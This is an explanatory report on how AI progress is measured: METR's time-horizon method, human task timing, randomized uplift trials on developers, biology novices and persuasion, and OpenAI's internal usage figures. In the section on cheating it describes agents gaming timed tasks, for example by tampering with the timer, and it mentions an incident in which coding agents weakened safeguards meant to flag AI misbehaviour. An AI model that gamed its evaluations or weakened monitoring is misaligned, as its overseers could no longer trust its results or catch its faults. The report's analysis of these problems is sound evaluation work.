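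The curve describes an average over tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a model the same kind of job every week may therefore see it nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected to the 50% bar, which is far below what most employers would accept. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it considers a 99% horizon impractical to measure. In the example above, the 99% horizon would be about 25 seconds. METR would need many more tasks about that long, which are hard to design and hard to time people on, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects stricter horizons to do the same.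 That is a reasonable answer about the pace of progress, but the 99% horizon would still be far shorter than the four-hour 50% horizon. As with pass@k, which figure matters depends on how easily the user can recognise a failure and try again.

Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. In a note from March 2026, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because the few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so that it crossed the 50% line later. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. METR also tried about a dozen other curves and methods, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower for recent models and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

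### How the models outgrew the tasks

METR introduced the method in March 2025, testing models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 170 tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark covered that range of models, so METR combined three. The one with the shortest tasks consisted of 66 single steps in a software developer's work, each taking one to 30 seconds. RE-Bench, which had the longest, is a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by how long they take humans, and on that scale the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

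According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human time of 53 more, and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives the two versions' horizons, with the 95% range in brackets, for some of the models that METR tested on both.

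| Model | Original suite, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so progress now looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89, though METR calculated the two trends from mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Any trend in horizons therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers happened to collect, and METR had no strict rule for selecting them.

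The new suite was soon too easy as well. Early in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

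The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for the model ran from five to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need tasks both easier and harder than that point, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks they had.

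A small change in the success rate on long tasks can nearly double the estimated horizon. If the curve above has a steepness of 0.5, a model that succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 28 hours, while one that succeeds on 70% has a horizon of 52 hours. In a set of 31 long tasks, the difference between 60% and 70% is about three tasks.

A few tasks had that sort of influence on Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the model's horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on it. Training on the public tasks would explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR suspects that the model is simply very good at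 making things faster or more accurate, as it had been on similar tests elsewhere.

METR also found a mistake in its own program, a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Such choices matter little for a model in the middle of the range, where many tasks constrain the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

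### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace.

An agent asked to make a program run faster might, for example, tamper with the timer. The testers can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. Counting it as a failure gives the lowest horizon and is the natural choice for a customer, who wanted a faster program and didn't get one. But it assumes the agent could not have done the work honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do, although finding the loophole may have taken some skill. Leaving it out can bias the result, because if the model cheats mainly when it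 is stuck, the remaining runs will be the ones it found easier.

An agent that spends a run manipulating the timer has hardly "tried", in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to speed up the program, so the run gives little evidence of whether it can. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR did this with some of the tasks it repaired for version 1.1 and removed others that were too easy to cheat on. A later model may still find loopholes that earlier ones missed.

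The effect is so large because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was near the top of the scale. For a model with a one-hour horizon, rescoring a few runs on long tasks would move the curve much less, since its position would depend mainly on the results of hundreds of shorter runs.

### Tasks that take a week

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the updated suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

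The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The report named GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and put the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate of doubling every seven months.

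In January METR had calculated a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) for the period since 2024. The longer figure in November need not mean that progress has slowed, because the tasks, models and period all differ, and the switch to version 1.1 alone had moved the estimate by 20 days. Both figures are much shorter than seven months, so it is hard to attribute the whole acceleration to one unlucky choice of tasks.

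Longer tasks let METR test stronger models, but they also make it harder to measure how long people take. To time three people on each of 30 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 90 weeks of professional work, and some of those people would fail. Even in version 1.1, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates.

### How long the tasks take people

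METR compared such estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Times from a single person were only a little better, with 80% within a factor of three. If four people complete a task, the geometric mean of their times should usually be within a factor of about 1.7.

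These errors make the best models look better than they are, because the tasks with the longest estimated times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the highest of many noisy scores probably owes something to luck. METR estimated the effect in its March note by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that frontier models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. In a cruder check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

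*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong nine days after the November update, found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores people's failed attempts at a task. Someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten, so dropping that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

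The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, as the arithmetic would suggest. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double, but the number of doublings between any two models stays the same. The estimated pace of progress changes only if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had its strongest people attempt the hardest tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short, and asks METR for the data to check this. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are right, but a typical professional would need 32 hours for the tasks marked as 16. Growth from one hour to the 16-hour mark would then be five doublings instead of four, and the doubling time would be a fifth shorter than METR reports. If the times for the longest tasks are too long, as METR suspects,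 the true doubling time would be longer than reported. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, so the trend is well supported against errors that affect all tasks alike but less so against errors that grow with task length.

Human time is also only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He reports that difficulty for AIs hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

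GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Much of that increase fell in the flat region, so it may have taken less improvement than it appears to on the chart. This does not apply to the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The most sweeping criticism is that the tasks are too artificial for the horizon to mean much. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He cites differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program scores all the tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be. None involves other agents, whether as colleagues or competitors. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes.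 He also objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of people like its own staff.

METR accepts much of this. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR graded the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

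METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It acknowledges that they started each task without prior context. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. A model with a four-hour horizon might therefore save an experienced employee much less than four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Both he and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) report lower success rates on real research tasks inside AI companies than METR's chart would suggest.

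Witkin's criticism is a strong objection to reading the horizon as the length of job that AI can take over, but a weaker objection to using it to compare models. METR gives successive models largely the same tasks, and a model that can finish a well-specified programming task of several hours has a capability that earlier models lacked, even if few jobs consist of such work. The small sample also doesn't affect the comparison much, as long as its errors apply to all tasks about equally.

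### Tasks that need judgement

Progress on clean tasks may not carry over to messy ones, partly because of how developers train models. They have improved models at programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answer, so benchmarks with automatic scoring tend to cover the skills that developers can most easily train.

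METR's November update included AI research tasks that no program can score. In one task, a model had to design a new evaluation, and METR's researchers judged its quality. This is difficult because a useful evaluation has to measure the intended ability, separate strong models from weak ones and be hard to cheat on. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

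Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. These accounts are not entirely consistent, but they agree that the models fall short of a good human researcher. METR's two ratings suggest that the models are improving at this kind of work too.

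The ratings can't be used to measure how fast models are improving, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no unit from which to calculate a doubling time. They also depend on what METR's own researchers find useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks, but he thinks much more work is needed.

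Another way to test judgement is to give agents a research question and ask the people who know it best to assess the answer. In a hypothetical example, a tester takes the questions from two unpublished papers, so that the answers cannot be in the agents' training data. The agents do all the engineering and write their own two papers, but the original authors reject both.

Two papers would be too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors might judge the work partly by how they approached the question themselves. Still, the agents would have failed at a different point from the one METR's older tasks cover. An automatic test that checked only whether the experiments ran might well have passed both papers.

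## Controlled trials with human participants

A controlled trial compares what people achieve with a model to what they achieve without it, and researchers call the difference uplift. Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model does in a harness that testers have built for it, but most people ask a model questions, accept some of its suggestions and do the rest of the work themselves. GDPval used a formula to estimate how much time a professional would save, whereas a trial can time people as they work.

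### Why assignment has to be random

Suppose a council lets its clerks use a model to summarise reports. Summaries written with the model take 20 minutes on average, and the others take 40. The model may have halved the time, but the clerks may have used it only for the shortest reports, or the fastest clerks may have been the most eager to try it. If the council tosses a coin for each report to decide whether the clerk may use the model, short reports, fast clerks and any differences nobody thought to record will tend to be spread evenly between the two conditions. A gap too large to be due to chance must then come from access to the model.

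Early trials suggested that AI speeds up programming. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned that a result from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 might not hold for other tools or later dates. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues had found that AI cut the time by 56%, but their task was to write a very basic web server, and the training data for models probably includes many of those.

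### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used real work. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

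Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. Defining the tasks first matters because AI can increase other measures of output, such as lines of code, without anyone getting more done. The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

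Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

METR's 95% range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is very uncertain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter standard for new causal claims, under which the probability of so large a difference arising by chance must be below 0.005. The slowdown would not meet that standard. The developers' mistake about their own speed is better established, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated.

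To look for causes, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the output was unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Their optimism may have led the developers to keep using AI when it was not helping. Several of the other factors would matter less to developers starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say that such developers might well be faster with AI.

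### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility of no effect, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

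The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A developer's choice of which tasks to submit can hide a large effect, even if a fair coin decides which of those tasks she may do with AI. Suppose all of her tasks take two hours without AI, and AI cuts half of them to one hour but doesn't speed up the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

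METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI. Others did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken them. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger than their estimates, and METR calls the method "now unreliable" in its progress report. The refusals do not prove a large speed-up, though, because the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI helped them.

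Cheaper substitutes for trials have so far given less precise results. METR (2026) had a judge model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven staff members and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which the researcher regards as a soft upper bound on the real benefit. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They reported a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's trial had measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The survey asked about value rather than speed and covered different people, but METR also has doubts about the size of the reported gains.

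Another solution is to give every participant AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model further. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, participants did not have to give up AI and could not hold back the tasks best suited to it. However, the trial measured only the newer model's advantage over the older one on a single task, not how much either improves on working without AI.

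### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people to do dangerous biological work. Models have beaten experts on biology benchmarks, but these consist of written questions, and laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and had them work alone on five practical tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

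The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The people with models did get further, and more of them than of those without models completed the stage in 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with a small harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they had specified in advance.

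Keeping AI away from the comparison group is harder than withholding a medicine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in their comparison group admitted occasionally using AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

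### What a trial of this size can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and wanted 90% power. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

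Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.282 gives 90% power. With the planned rates, $n$ is 72, close to the researchers' target of about 75.

The tasks were much harder than expected. If the true success rates were 6.6% without models and twice that with them, the formula gives about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as took part. The researchers later calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. Most trials of this size would therefore miss a model that nearly doubled the number of novices who succeed. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025,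 but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

Most earlier studies were smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, a pilot with ten and one by OpenAI with 100. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and not seek statistical power at all. Such descriptions can reveal where novices get stuck, but a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how many more novices would succeed, and a handful of participants is too few to estimate that.

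On tasks that people can do at a computer, the effect was large enough for a small study of 57 novices to detect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The people in the laboratory also had these models, so the difference in results is probably due more to the kind of task than to the models.

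Models alone often did better than novices using models. A benchmark cannot measure this loss, because it leaves out the person who has to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never gave one a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some of the work may have been easier to learn by watching someone do it.

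### Persuasion

Testers cannot use an answer key to check whether an argument will change a reader's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, measured persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It compared how persuasive AI working alone and human persuaders were, but did not measure how much AI would help a human persuader.

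In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a person, without telling them which, and they rated the proposal again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

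The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics. The best performers in every group except the first could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
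| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a direct comparison, coaching improved the debaters' results by one point, which could be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, the strongest people in the study, with a margin of less than two points either way. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write.

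The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity. The sums are tiny, but a donation of real money is harder to dismiss than a changed rating.

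The effects had mostly worn off by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect was no longer detectable either. All the participants were volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger in writing, so the results may not extend to spoken conversations or to conversations with a trusted friend.

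### How far the results trail the models

By the time a trial appears, developers have usually released newer models than the ones it used.

| Trial | Fieldwork | Published | Models used | Frontier models by then included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, first trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Developers, second trial | from August 2025 | February 2026 | various, in tools such as Claude Code and Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro |
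| Biology | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and others | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Persuasion | October 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor 4.1, Grok 4.20, ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

The biology results came out almost eight months after the trial began. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, as reported in November, it grows more than fourfold in that time. The persuasion study took as long from its first conversation to publication, but its researchers used newer models in later experiments, so its most recent results were only about a month old at publication.

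Updating the models during a trial makes the result harder to interpret, because the help available to participants changes while researchers are measuring its effect. GPT-5, for example, became available to participants in the biology trial about two weeks before it ended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed, but the longer the trial runs, the older that version becomes.

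Trials are also expensive. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, METR's first trial cost about $74,000 in developers' pay alone. The biology participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not including the laboratory and staff. Each trial also tests only one kind of person doing one kind of work. To find out whether the same AI tools would have slowed down beginners, or experienced developers on a new project, METR would have needed to recruit other people and run another trial.

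## Evidence from models in everyday use

Far more people already use these models at work than take part in trials of the same models. The software usually records what they asked for and what the model did, and sometimes whether they kept the result. Their tasks include complications that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as a half-finished project or a request that makes sense only to someone who was at yesterday's meeting. If the council's clerks used a model to summarise reports, the records would include the scan with a missing page and the report in which the treasurer and the engineer disagree about the cost of repairs.

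Records can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident report from October in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Testers can write a test for this now that someone has noticed it.

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) covers a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a sample of individual users, 70.2% had made at least one request that the study estimated would save more than an hour of human work. The figure doesn't show how often Codex succeeded at such requests. It also depends on how much people use the tool. If one request in 50 is that large, someone who makes a hundred requests has an 87% chance of making at least one.

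### Who chooses the tasks

People tend to give a model the tasks they expect it to manage. Suppose the clerks receive equal numbers of short and long reports, and the model summarises 90% of the short ones correctly but only 20% of the long ones. If the clerks hand over everything, the success rate is 55%. After a few weeks they keep the long reports for themselves, and the rate rises to 90% with no change in the model. The clerks then get a better model, which correctly summarises 95% of the short reports and 40% of the long ones. They hand over everything again, and the rate falls to 67.5%. Anyone who saw only the three rates would think the model had improved greatly and then got worse.

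The overall rate is an average,

$$s=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the success rate on tasks of type $k$ and $w_k$ is that type's share of the work. An analyst can keep the shares fixed and let only the success rates change. With equal shares throughout, the clerks' figures go from 55% to 67.5%, which is the real improvement. But this corrects only for differences that somebody recorded. If the clerks also learn to hand over only the long reports that are clearly written, the rate for long reports will rise too.

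A more reliable test would be to give the model a random sample of all the work, including tasks that people would have kept for themselves, or to run the new model on the old model's tasks. Both take extra effort, whereas usage records already exist, which is part of their appeal.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind. In November 2026, it reported that its agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

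OpenAI made these estimates itself. In an earlier report, from September, it explained that it had used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records of work and sorts them by outcome. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine, and it left out uncertain cases. The length of a task was an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI updated its method for the comparison of March and October, so those rates should not be compared with those in the September report.

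Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the reported success rate considerably. Suppose a classifier labels 46 tasks as successes, 54 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% (46 of 130) to 58% (76 of 130). The classifier may also miss errors, as judge models do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

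The rates for August to October differ greatly by type of work. The table lists both broad categories and more specific tasks, which may overlap. Its figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of work | Success without help |
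|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate could raise the average by itself. If monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the work and the rest was code for running models, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents did not improve. Something similar may have happened, since OpenAI said in September that researchers had notably increased their use of agents since January for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. Researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which may have lowered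 the average. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for part of the rise. Comparing tasks of equal length doesn't solve this, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour programming job can differ greatly in difficulty. Both rates at least doubled while the models were also improving on independent tests, so some of the gain is probably real, but the figures do not show how much.

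The rates also depend on what counts as help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Rescuing an agent from a serious mistake counts as an intervention, but so does asking for a different chart. If the rate measures only success without help, neither task counts as a success, even though an agent that needs one sentence of guidance in six hours could still save a researcher most of a day.

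### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In November, Naam compared such company data with time horizons in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He put the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart. The horizons he derived from benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the well-known charts of AI progress give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do in the real world.

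The nine-hour figure is an extrapolation. Naam used a rule of thumb that five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index go with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The highest measured value he mentions is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so nine hours is a little more than one doubling beyond it. That is not far, but Mythos was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

The 16-minute figure is also an indirect estimate, because Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. A rough check is to draw the type of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two published rates for each month, placing the tasks at the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

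| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure, but partly by luck, since the table doesn't include his adjustment. Such adjustments change the horizon a lot because it lies far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. If one request in five would have failed whatever the agent did, correcting for that would raise the October figure from 16 minutes to 44 and shrink the gap with the benchmarks from 33 times to 12.

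Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The table suggests that this depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon grew by about 30%, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is moderately slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's tasks. If the curves are accurate, the agents got much better at long tasks but remained nearly as unreliable on short ones.

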